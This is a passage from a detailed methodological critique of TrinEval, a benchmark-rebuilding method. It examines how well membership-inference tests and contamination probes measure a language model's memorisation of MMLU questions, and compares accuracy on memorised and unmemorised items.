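One possible cause is that the extractor is given the correct answer before it selects which words of the question to keep, as in the pens example. *WikiHint* (2024), a study of hints for factual questions, found that models wrote shorter hints when they had the answer, and suggests that these hints were more effective. Length is a poor measure of a hint's effectiveness, so this is only weak evidence that TrinEval's extractor reveals anything about the answer. Extracting the same items again with the answer hidden from the extractor would test this directly.

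The extractor's check could also produce a gain even if the rebuilt questions contain no hints. It screens the triplets but not the original wording, so the surviving items lean towards those that are easy for the extractor in rebuilt form. However, GPT-4o applied the same check to its own triplets and showed no gain, so the check is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model may also find its own triplets easier than another model would. *Silencer* (2025) calls this self-bias when a model takes a benchmark that it generated. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one behind TrinEval, studied self-bias in translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, and scored the results with an independent metric. On average, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 of a place better on its own texts than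 on those of the other two.

When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts became easier to translate. For Gemini's texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, although the improvement was much smaller for the other two models. An extractor that writes the triplet with the answer in view is in a similar position, but it has far less room to make the question easier for the same model. It mostly copies phrases from a question that a person wrote, whereas those models wrote whole texts in languages they handled poorly.

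The cause may also be more innocent, such as a triplet that is clearer than a badly written original question. Scoring could be another cause, because Xu and colleagues used text-matching rules to find the chosen letter in each reply. If those rules missed Qwen-Max's answers more often on the original items because of how it phrased them, those items would count as wrong. The published counts are not enough to separate these causes.

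Contamination would not explain the gain, since memorised text should help at least as much with the original wording. But it makes the high agreement less reassuring, because a model that has memorised an item can fill in whatever the triplet leaves out. Xu and colleagues argue that using strong commercial models limits interference from memorisation, but those models may well have seen MMLU too.

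### The human check

People are less likely than models to have memorised the benchmark, so Xu and colleagues also asked three annotators to review a sample of 112 items, one from each of 56 subjects for each of the two extractors. The annotators answered the rebuilt item, then the original, and then rated from 1 to 5 how well the triplet preserved the knowledge needed.

| Measure | Qwen-Max | GPT-4o |
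|---|---|---|
| Right in both forms | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Right only in the original form | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Right only in the rebuilt form | 0% | 0% |
| Average preservation rating | 4.10 | 4.37 |

The percentages leave out items that the annotators got wrong in both forms. The unrounded percentages match 26 of 27 items for Qwen-Max and 29 of 30 for GPT-4o, or multiples of these numbers if the results pool the three annotators' answers. If the results are not pooled, the annotators could answer only about half of the sample, and each figure for "right only in the original form" represents one item.

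Because annotators answer the rebuilt item before they see the full question, this check is better at finding triplets that lack information than triplets that give the answer away. If information is missing, an annotator may get the rebuilt item wrong and then correct the answer after reading the full question. But an annotator who gets the answer from a hint in the triplet can repeat it for the original question, and the item counts as right in both forms. The zero in the third row is therefore almost to be expected, however many hints there were. Giving each form to different people would avoid this problem.

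The average ratings are hard to interpret. A 4 means that something is in the wrong field of the triplet but does no harm, and a 2 means that major information is missing or unnecessary information is included. An average of 4.1 could come from nearly all 4s, or from 70 per cent 5s and 30 per cent 2s. The share of items rated 1 or 2 would be much more useful.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that Qwen-Max sometimes omitted background from long questions and entered "N/A" as the context. This is the first kind of failure, yet Qwen-Max is the extractor whose accuracy rose. Either something else raised its accuracy by more than these omissions lowered it, or it could answer without the missing context.

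A sample of this size can rule out a very high failure rate. If a fifth of the triplets had lost essential information, the chance of finding at most one failure among 27 items would be only about 2 per cent. But one failure in 27 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 19 per cent, and a gain like Qwen-Max's would amount to only two items in 56. The sample also weights every subject equally, although some contribute many more items than others. The sample supports the claim that most triplets are usable, but it is too small to show that conversion errors are smaller than the memorisation effect an analyst hopes to measure.

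### Flaws in the options and the wording

Even a faithful triplet inherits any flaws in the original options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for such flaws, with criteria from research on school and university exams. The tool also searches the web for each question. It found 45 per cent of the sampled MMLU questions online, which adds to the doubt about using a strong model to check its own triplets.

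To find shortcuts, the tool gives three models only the options and asks each to choose an answer and guess the missing question. It flags an item if the models choose correctly but their guess does not match the real question. For example, the options for one item are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. Picking the can because it is the only drink is a shortcut, but Balepur and colleagues do not count it as a flaw if a model works out that the question is probably about recycling. On MMLU, the models chose correctly from the options alone on 49 per cent of the questions, but the tool flagged only 9 per cent as having shortcuts.

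For TrinEval, the remaining 40 per cent also need a closer look, because a model that can reconstruct a question from its options may have either reasoned well or memorised the item. The wording of the guess can help to show which. A vague guess such as "something about recycling" suggests inference, while an exact copy of a long question suggests memorisation.

The tool also checks each item against 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions. It flagged 64 per cent of the MMLU questions for breaking at least two of them. Ten models averaged 77 per cent accuracy on those questions and 83 per cent on the rest. Poor writing may well lower scores, but the two groups could also differ in difficulty. The table below applies five of the rules to rebuilt items.

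| Rule | MMLU questions that break it | Likely effect of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| The item contains no unnecessary text | 28.5% | Better, but finding the relevant details may have been part of the task |
| The options are similar in length and detail | 24.6% | None, since the options stay the same |
| The right answer does not combine elements that recur in the wrong ones | 18.9% | None, for the same reason |
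| The question states the problem without relying on the options | 18.8% | None or worse, since the triplet is not a full question |
| The wording is clear | 8.6% | Mixed, since fragments can be clearer or more obscure than the sentence they came from |

Another rule is that the right answer should not repeat words from the question. Balepur and colleagues give the example, "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?", where the answer is "leave work". An extractor can strengthen this cue without adding anything, by keeping the words the question shares with the right option and dropping those it shares with the wrong ones. A simple program could count the shared words before and after rebuilding and flag the items where the balance has shifted towards the right answer.

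Balepur and colleagues validated the tool with 8,042 human judgements. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On shortcuts, the best model matched the human label for 82 per cent of 271 items, with a kappa of 0.61. Two people agreed on 84 per cent of a smaller set, so the model was almost as consistent as a person. These labels show only whether the guessed question matched the real one, not whether a model used a shortcut. On writing errors, the best single model also reached 82 per cent, with a kappa of 0.53 for benchmark questions but only 0.33 for a separate set of university exam questions. Because agreement is only moderate, the tool is better for comparing large sets of items than for deciding whether to discard a particular one.

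Running it on the original and rebuilt versions would show whether the extractor had introduced flaws, which is a risk when models edit questions. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to correct the writing errors in questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, but 56 to 68 per cent of the questions gained a new one. TrinEval's extractor rewrites much less, so it should introduce fewer errors.

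### A more informative check

The most useful change would be to have a different model answer the items. Qwen-Max and GPT-4o could each answer both sets of items in their original and rebuilt forms. If GPT-4o also gained on Qwen-Max's triplets, the cause would probably be the triplets or which items survived. If Qwen-Max also gained on GPT-4o's triplets, it would probably just be better at the format. If Qwen-Max gained only on its own triplets, that would suggest self-bias. The ideal model would never have seen the benchmark, so comparing its results on each original item and its rebuilt version would measure fidelity, meaning how closely the rebuilt items reproduce an uncontaminated model's results. Running the original items twice would show how many changes are noise.

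It would also help to remove the options and have the model write its own answer, once from the triplet and once from the original question. More right answers from the triplet would suggest that it contains hints, and fewer would suggest that it leaves out information the model needs. This check works only for questions that make sense without their options, so it would exclude the activation-record item.

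The options-only run is useful here too, because an item that the model can answer from its options alone is little help in detecting whether the triplet has lost something from the original question. This may apply to nearly half of the questions in MMLU, so the comparison of the two forms is more sensitive if the analyst also reports it without these questions.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) faced a similar problem with hints for questions about images, because the model that wrote the training hints had seen the answers. The researchers tested whether a hint and the options, without the question or image, led to the answer more often than the options alone. This test would not work unchanged for TrinEval, because a triplet is meant to replace the question and so should lead to the answer more often than the options alone. The researchers also read 100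 randomly chosen hints and found none that revealed the answer, and the same check could be done with triplets. Even if none of 100 triplets revealed the answer, that would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Human reviewers should concentrate on the items whose result changes. Qwen-Max has 399 of these, and reviewing them along with 100 unchanged items would take about 25 hours at three minutes each. The unchanged items matter because a contaminated model can answer from memory even when the triplet is missing needed information. Reviewers should know the subject but not which items changed. They should judge separately whether the triplet lacks anything needed and whether it makes the right option easier to find.

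## Measuring how much of the original text the model has stored

To separate memorisation from capability, TrinEval needs a measure of how well the tested model remembers the benchmark's text. Xu and colleagues use an extraction test, which gives a yes or no for each question, and the memorisation score F_m, which gives a number.

### Reproducing the options word for word

The extraction test treats the question as the start of a text and the four options as its continuation. The prompt describes the model as an expert on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, names the subject and shows five complete examples. It then gives the question, the heading "Options:" and the label "A.", and the model continues from there, always picking the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so repeated runs should give the same text. The item counts as memorised only if the model reproduces the options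 exactly.

By this standard, Llama 2 had memorised 982 of the 14,006 questions (7.0 per cent), Mistral 915 (6.5 per cent) and Vicuna 909 (6.5 per cent). A model is very unlikely to reproduce four long options by chance, so a match on such an item is strong evidence of memorisation.

Other option lists are much easier to produce. In the subject called moral scenarios, every question has the same four options, from "Wrong, Wrong" to "Not wrong, Not wrong", so a model can copy them from the five examples. Xu and colleagues noticed this and report removing every question with an option that appears more than once in the dataset, but their question counts don't match that description. They removed only 36 of the 14,042 questions in the released test set, while moral scenarios alone has 895. If those questions stayed in, copying could account for nearly all of the 909 to 982 "memorised" items.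 A count by subject would settle this, and taking the examples from a different subject would prevent the copying.

Completion tests can also give false positives without any examples to copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Some had near-copies in the remaining data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 per cent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter model and found that many of the completed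 texts were software licences and other boilerplate. A near-copy of a benchmark question is still contamination, so only the patterned texts count as false positives.

The test also misses many stored questions, because a model that changes even one word in option D fails. Golchin and Surdeanu (2025), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. They then took 100 of those texts, gave the models the first 40 to 70 per cent of each, and asked for the rest. Even counting near-exact matches, the models reproduced at most one text in a hundred. Failing an extraction test is therefore weak evidence that a model never trained on the item.

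### The memorisation score

F_m replaces the yes or no with a continuous score:

F_m(x) = (1 / |M|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in M

Here x is the text, xᵢ is its i-th token, M is the set of the 10 per cent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and |M| is the number of tokens in M. The formula is Min-K%, a 2023 test of whether a text was in a model's training data, with K set to 10. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probabilities, and a text from the training data contains fewer. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect the ones that are easy to predict. For multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues apply the formula to the text of the options.

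Suppose the Mercury question has four options, each on its own line of five tokens: the letter, a full stop, the number, "days" and a line break. The options then contain 20 tokens, so F_m is the average of the two lowest log-probabilities. The table gives invented probabilities for the four numbers in three models. All other tokens have a probability of at least 0.95.

| Token | Model that does not know the planets' years | Model that knows them but never saw the question | Model that has stored the question |
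|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 225 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 365 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 687 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| F_m | −3.57 | −0.80 | −0.13 |

In the first model, the two lowest probabilities are 0.02 and 0.04. Their logarithms are −3.91 and −3.22, and the average is −3.57.

The middle column shows the score's main weakness, which is that capability can raise it even though it is meant to measure memorisation separately. The options are the years of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars in order, so a model with some knowledge of astronomy can predict them without having been trained on the question. Its F_m is much closer to that of the model with the stored question than to that of the model with neither.

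Conventional lists cause the same problem. After "A. 0" and "B. 1", most models will predict 2 and 3, and after "True, True" and "False, False" the remaining two options are nearly certain. But a long option containing a rare name can get a low score even if the model was trained on it several times. Because a short list has few tokens, one or two can determine the result.

Xu and colleagues claim only modest precision for F_m. They want it to be statistically valid over many questions so that they can compare groups. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this approach in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, where they argue that tests of this kind work on large language models, but only when they combine evidence from many documents. Combining many questions averages out random errors, but it does not remove a bias that affects thousands of them in the same direction,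 such as the effect of knowing the subject. Judging from F_m whether a model has stored one particular question would also require more precision than comparing large groups.

As a check, Xu and colleagues compared F_m with a similar score, Min-K%++, and found a correlation of 0.90. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains how the two differ. Min-K%++ takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that point, and divides by the standard deviation, then averages the lowest values as Min-K% does. Both scores start from the same log-probabilities and focus on the lowest values, so a high correlation is expected. The correlation suggests that using Min-K%++ instead would have changed little, but both scores could be wrong about the same questions.

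### Whether such tests work on large models

Researchers call this kind of test a membership inference attack because they use it to infer whether a text was a "member" of the training data. They usually report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Xu and colleagues cite Min-K%'s high AUC on WikiMIA in support of F_m. WikiMIA is a test set whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after the start of 2023. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that this is weak evidence because articles from different periods use different words. Earlier researchers had shown that a simple classifier that looked only at the words in an article could identify 94.7 per cent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the non-members.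 This was far better than any test that used the language model.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517 on Pythia-12B, the largest model, when members and non-members came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The AUC rose to 0.719 when the non-members were articles created from August 2023 onwards. The model and the members' source were the same in both tests, so most of the apparent success came from the choice of non-members.

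Wang and colleagues made an even cleaner comparison by taking a Pythia model partway through training and comparing texts it had already been trained on with texts it would be trained on next. Because the training data is in random order, the two groups don't differ in any other way, and classifiers without access to the model performed at chance. Min-K% also performed at chance, with an AUC between 0.489 and 0.502 for five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

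Results are slightly better for newer and larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 tests on OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched members and non-members for vocabulary, and where possible for date and quality, and excluded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best test had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Min-K% and 0.56 for Min-K%++.

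*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested a stronger attack, which trains many additional models for comparison to estimate how predictable a text is anyway. The attack worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This suggests that a single text often leaves only a faint trace in a large model, whatever the test.

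Benchmark questions may be easier to detect than most training text, because they can appear many times in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that membership tests improved steadily as models trained on the same data more times. In the OLMo 2 study, the arithmetic problems of GSM8K were much easier to detect than ordinary text. The eight better tests averaged an AUC of 0.88 on them, compared with 0.59 on everything except three sets of specially written mathematics data. Repetition alone does not explain the gap, since some web text had appeared more often but was harder to detect.

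The same is not necessarily true for MMLU. The GSM8K texts averaged about 209 tokens, so a score based on the lowest 10 per cent uses about 21 tokens. A short list of MMLU options may supply only two. F_m is probably more informative for GSM8K, where Xu and colleagues apply it to the official worked solutions.

### Adding cues to the prompt

Xu and colleagues also used F_m to test whether rebuilding a question makes the model rely less on memory. They reasoned that a web crawler copying a benchmark's page will often put neighbouring questions in the same training passage. Showing a contaminated model the benchmark's name or some neighbouring questions should therefore help it recall the next question.

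Xu and colleagues measured F_m for original and rebuilt items in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, first without cues and then with more added each time. The cues were the dataset's name, examples from its development set (a small separate set meant for use in prompts), and the questions that come just before the tested one in the test set. F_m generally rose as they added cues, but it rose less for the rebuilt items. Even with the strongest cues, the rebuilt items had a lower average F_m than the original items had without cues. They conclude that the new format greatly reduces the influence of memorisation.

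F_m may also rise because the examples show the model how long the options are, how they begin and whether they are numbers. This makes the next list of options easier to predict even if the model has never seen the benchmark. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect in a test that puts an unseen text before the one being examined. The unseen text should disrupt recall, but on GSM8K it raised the probabilities of memorised problems, because the rigid format turned it into a worked example.

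Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called CoDeC in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It compares the average log-probability of a text with and without another text from the same dataset in front of it. A rise suggests that the data is new to the model. For a Pythia model, the extra text raised the probabilities on GSM8K, which was not in its training data, and lowered them on scientific abstracts, which were. They suggest that a model already trained on the data learns little from another example, which also interferes with its recall of the stored sequence. The score, which is the share of texts whose probability falls, was above 80 per cent for nearly all training datasets and below 60 per cent for nearly all unseen ones.

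On this reading, the rise in F_m would be evidence against contamination, but the two experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion. CoDeC uses a random text as the example and averages over nearly all tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues sometimes used the immediate neighbours and looked only at the least likely tokens. If a model has stored whole pages of the benchmark, the correct neighbours may well help it. Comparing neighbours in their published order with the same neighbours shuffled would isolate this effect, because both versions demonstrate the format equally well.

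### Why the rebuilt items may score lower

The options are identical in the original and rebuilt items, so any difference in F_m must come from the text before them. Rebuilding removes some of the wording that could trigger recall, which is the effect Xu and colleagues want. But it also introduces an unusual layout of labelled fields and may omit words that would help any reader guess the options. For example, if the original question asks for a length of time "in Earth days" and the triplet leaves that out, "days" becomes less likely for every model.

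Small changes to a text can alter its membership score. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in texts from the training data, a test based on average log-probability no longer classified them as members. Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels and altered spacing lowered CoDeC's contamination scores even for data the model had trained on. Part of that fall may be a real loss of recall, since the wrong labels can break a stored sequence. The rest comes from the format, and F_m cannot separate the two.

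The missing control is to apply the same conversion to questions the model cannot have seen. Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna all date from 2023 or early 2024, so questions written since then would work. Suppose rebuilding MMLU questions lowers average F_m by 1.1, from −2.0 to −3.1, and rebuilding new questions lowers it by 0.9, from −2.9 to −3.8. Then only the difference of 0.2 could be due to a loss of stored text, and the remaining 0.9 would be the effect of the format.

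The new questions must resemble the old ones, or the control will have the same flaw as WikiMIA. They should cover the same subjects, avoid recent events, and have options of similar length and type. Comparing each question with its rebuilt version also helps, because a question that is hard to predict in both forms does not distort the difference. The analyst can check the similarity by training a simple word-based classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the sets are not similar enough.

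Even a well-controlled fall in F_m would not rule out carry-over, because F_m measures whether the model could have written the options, whereas answering a rebuilt item only requires recognising them. Running Reddy M and Karmakar's test with a hidden wrong option on the rebuilt item would come closer to the conditions under which the model answers it.

### A quiz on the exact wording

Golchin and Surdeanu's data contamination quiz tests recognition, and the model only has to answer with a letter. For each of 100 texts from a dataset, GPT-4 writes four versions with some words replaced by synonyms. The tested model then has to pick out the original text. A model that has memorised the wording should be able to do this even though all the versions mean nearly the same.

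Because models favour certain positions, the quiz has two rounds. The first offers the four rewordings and a fifth option, "none of these", so any preference among the first four letters cannot come from recognising the original. A letter that the model picks in fewer than 20 of the 100 questions is safe to use. In the second round, the original takes the place of the rewording at a safe letter, and the researchers repeat this for every such letter. The highest success rate is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects it for chance:

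(p₂ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

where p₂ is the success rate and p₁ is how often the model picked the same letter in the first round.

On the training set of AG News, a collection of news articles, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and "none of these" 71 times in the first round, and never chose B, C or D. When the original was placed at B, GPT-4 chose it 88 times, compared with 80 times at C and 75 at D. The estimate is therefore 88 per cent, and the correction does not change it because p₁ is zero. When a new rewording replaced the original at B, GPT-4 still never chose B.

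The quiz also did well on the models that Golchin and Surdeanu had trained specifically to test it. The upper estimates were 70 to 87 per cent when all 100 texts came from the training set, 47 to 49 per cent when half did, and 2 to 5 per cent when none did.

The middle result is less accurate than it looks. With GPT-3.5 and one of the datasets, the quiz flagged 48 texts, but the published precision of 72.9 per cent means that only 35 of them were among the 50 the model had trained on. The other 13 were false positives, which happened to offset most of the 15 texts the quiz missed. In the other three cases, it wrongly flagged 5 to 10 of the 50 unseen texts. An estimate for a whole dataset can therefore be nearly right even when many individual classifications are wrong.

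The quiz's success on recently trained models also may not carry over to text from pretraining. In the OLMo 2 study, where the researchers knew which texts the model had seen, the quiz had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A model probably memorises wording much more clearly from intensive training on a small set than from a few appearances among trillions of tokens.

### Choosing a probe

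The probes differ in the access they require and in how they go wrong.

| Probe | What it needs | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction test | The model's answers | Options that the model can copy from the examples or continue as a pattern |
| F_m | Token probabilities | Conventional options, or options the model can predict from knowledge |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Datasets so varied that an example does not help |
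| Data contamination quiz | The model's answers, and a second model to write the rewordings | An original that reads more naturally than its rewordings |
| Search of the training data | The training data | A question that was in the data but that the model did not retain |

A further drawback of CoDeC for TrinEval is that it cannot show which questions a model has stored, because it detects familiarity with a dataset's style as well as its content. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. The method also fails on some chat models. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 per cent on every dataset because it tended to end the text and start a conversation.

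For a closed model, usually only the extraction test and the quiz are available. For an open model, an analyst can improve F_m by subtracting the score of a second model that was not trained on the benchmark, which removes some of the effect of predictable options. Duan and colleagues found that this kind of correction raised the AUC on Wikipedia from about 0.52 to 0.58 for the largest Pythia model, but that a suitable second model was hard to find. The second model should have about the same knowledge of the subject as the tested model, or the difference between their scores will again partly reflect knowledge.

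The OLMo models allow a more direct check because their training data is public. An analyst could search this data for each MMLU question, match the questions found there to similar ones that are absent, and see whether F_m is higher for the first group. If it is not, an estimate of memorisation for that model should not include F_m.

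## Comparing accuracy on memorised and unmemorised questions

Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna were on average 47.2 per cent less accurate on the MMLU questions they had memorised than on the rest. A question counted as memorised if the model could reproduce its options word for word, as was the case for 909 to 982 questions. The gap appeared in all three models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. If memorising a benchmark raised a model's score, the models should have done better on the memorised questions.

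The 47.2 per cent drop must be relative, so a model with 50 per cent accuracy on the unmemorised questions would have about 26 per cent on the memorised ones. A drop of 47.2 percentage points would be implausible, because even a high starting accuracy would fall below chance. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 66.0 per cent on MMLU for Gemma 7B, a model of similar size, and a drop of 47.2 points from even that level would leave about 19 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

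Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that models learn in two distinct ways: rote memorisation, which lets a model repeat a text without understanding it, and what they call genuine capability learning, in which the model absorbs the knowledge behind the text. They designed TrinEval to measure the two separately, partly because this comparison sorted questions into only two groups and relied on accuracy.

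### Whether the memorised questions are harder

Xu and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation, that the memorised questions happen to be difficult. They describe most of them as "relatively simple" because they are not in MMLU-Pro. Wang, Ma and colleagues built this harder benchmark by removing easy and faulty questions from MMLU, adding questions from other sources and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. MMLU-Pro contains about half of the MMLU questions that the three models had not memorised, but only 70 of the 982 that Llama 2 had memorised, 36 of Mistral's 915 and 16 of Vicuna's 909.

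However, a question can be missing from MMLU-Pro without being easy. Wang, Ma and colleagues first had eight small models answer MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. Another 1,241 questions passed this filter but are not in the final benchmark. Experts rejected some because the answer was wrong, information was missing or the question did not suit a multiple-choice format.

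If the first filter had removed the memorised questions as "too easy", the low accuracy on them would be hard to explain. At least five of the eight models answered each "too easy" question correctly, so the eight averaged at least 62.5 per cent on those questions. One of the eight was Llama 2 7B, which Xu and colleagues also tested. A different prompt could explain some extra errors, but probably not an accuracy of about half the usual level on more than 900 questions. It is more likely that most of these questions are missing from MMLU-Pro for another reason.

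Using the filter to measure difficulty is also circular. The small models may have memorised some MMLU questions themselves, so a question could count as easy because it had leaked.

### A subject with identical options

The moral scenarios subject could explain both the low accuracy and the absence from MMLU-Pro. Its questions all have the same options, which a model can copy from the examples. Each of the 895 questions describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong. For example, if the first action is keeping a lost wallet and the second is lending a neighbour a ladder, the answer is "Wrong, Not wrong".

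The later version of Xu and colleagues' paper reports removing these easy-to-copy questions, but its total of 14,006 is too high for that, whichever published count of the full test set is used. The earlier version gives the same total and attributes it only to removing duplicates. Each memorised group is also the same size in both versions, although removing easy-to-copy questions should have made these groups smaller.

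A comparison with MMLU-Pro also suggests that moral scenarios stayed in. For every model, the number of memorised questions missing from MMLU-Pro is close to 895:

| Model | Memorised | Of these, in MMLU-Pro | Not in MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 982 | 70 | 912 |
| Mistral | 915 | 36 | 879 |
| Vicuna | 909 | 16 | 893 |

The question counts in the MMLU-Pro paper suggest that the benchmark excludes moral scenarios, though the paper does not say whether it does. The subject presumably belongs to the Philosophy group, which fell from 1,248 questions after the filter for easy ones to 499 in the final benchmark, a loss of 60 per cent. The four other groups that come entirely from MMLU (law, health, history and "other") lost between 3 and 11 per cent at the same stage. Dropping moral scenarios would also make sense because two judgements of "wrong" or "not wrong" have only four combinations,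 so the options could not be expanded to ten.

If MMLU-Pro contains no moral scenarios questions, it includes almost exactly half of the rest of MMLU. If it also includes half of the other memorised questions, moral scenarios would account for about 842 of Llama 2's memorised questions, 843 of Mistral's and 877 of Vicuna's, or 86 to 96 per cent of each group.

Small models do very badly on this subject. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* ranks 77 models from a public leaderboard by their accuracy on the 895 questions. The best, a model with 70 billion parameters, answered 63.1 per cent correctly, but 59 of the 77 scored 27.7 per cent or less, which is close to chance. The published scores don't include the three models that Xu and colleagues tested, but two models based on Llama 2 7B, as Vicuna is, scored 25.5 and 31.2 per cent. The format may add to the difficulty, since a model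 has to judge both actions correctly and then find the letter for that combination.

These scores would produce a gap of about the right size. A model that answered 26 per cent of the memorised questions correctly would need about 49 per cent on the rest for the relative difference to be 47.2 per cent, and 49 per cent is plausible for a seven-billion-parameter model from that period. The surprising result might then mean only that small models do worse on moral scenarios than on the rest of MMLU.

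This explanation is an inference from published counts, and neither paper tests it. Xu and colleagues may have removed the subject and misreported the total, and the match in size may be a coincidence. Their human check covered 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects, so one subject apparently had no usable triplets. If that subject was moral scenarios, Xu and colleagues might have removed it at the start, or the extractor might have discarded its two-part questions. If the extractor discarded them, the problem would affect the 47.2 per cent figure but not the scores on the rebuilt items.

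Checking this would require the lists of memorised questions, so that moral scenarios could be removed and the comparison repeated. Even then, the result might be inconclusive. On the estimates above, about 140 memorised questions would remain for Llama 2, 72 for Mistral and 32 for Vicuna. The margins of error for accuracy would be roughly 8, 12 and 17 percentage points respectively, so a modest effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

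### Reconstructing medical questions from their options

A more recent study, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), found that models do better on the questions they seem to remember. It tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 2,576 medical questions. The questions came from MedQA-USMLE, based on the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, based on Indian medical entrance exams; and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US exam. Each model answered the questions with and without the options. It also tried to reconstruct each question from its options alone. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the reconstruction asked for the same thing as the original.

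The models could reconstruct between 9.3 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) and 26.8 per cent (Qwen 3.7 Plus) of the questions. All twelve models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. The table shows the averages.

| Format | Reconstructed | Not reconstructed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

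The accuracy gap between the reconstructed questions and the others roughly doubles in percentage points when the options are removed, partly because scores with options are already close to the maximum. With options, the models gave about 7.6 right answers for each wrong one on the reconstructed questions and 4.3 on the others. Without options, the figures were 1.7 and 0.94. The odds of a right answer were therefore about 1.8 times higher on the reconstructed questions in both formats, and Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the doubling does not hold for odds.

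If reconstruction identifies memorised questions, those questions could not account for most of the scores. Each model both reconstructed and correctly answered between 6.9 and 25.2 per cent of all questions. It answered another 55.9 to 71.0 per cent correctly but could not reconstruct them. However, a model may have memorised a question and still fail to reconstruct it, so memory may have contributed to more correct answers than the first range indicates.

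The options mattered much more. Without them, average accuracy fell by 31.3 points, from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and every model lost roughly 24 to 40 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to rule out options or recognise the right one. The drop probably overstates this effect, because some of the questions make little sense without their options. For example, one from MedMCQA asks for "the true statement" about a particular tooth.

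### Whether a reconstruction shows memory

These results depend on the judge, so Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it on pairs of questions for which they knew the right verdict. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. They also made harder pairs, such as a reconstruction paired with the most similar question from elsewhere in the data, and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, label them. The judge agreed with 93.3 per cent of the clear labels, accepting 84 per cent of the true matches and rejecting 96 per cent of the false ones.

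A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 verdicts from the judge, agreed with 49 and rated the other as borderline. All 50 were on answers that models had written without seeing the options, so the check supports the accuracy figures but not the reconstruction rates.

Even with a perfect judge, a successful reconstruction might not mean that the model had memorised the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal caution that a model can also infer a question from distinctive options. Given only "88 days, 225 days, 365 days, 687 days", a model that knows some astronomy could guess that the question asks how long a planet takes to orbit the Sun. If it also guessed the right planet, its answer would count as a reconstruction.

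Their follow-up checks suggest that most of the reconstructions were inferred rather than recalled. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 reconstructions that the judge had accepted. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. The absence of such details is weak evidence on its own, because the prompt had asked for a short question without invented details about the patient, so a model that remembered the patient's age and symptoms had little reason to include them.

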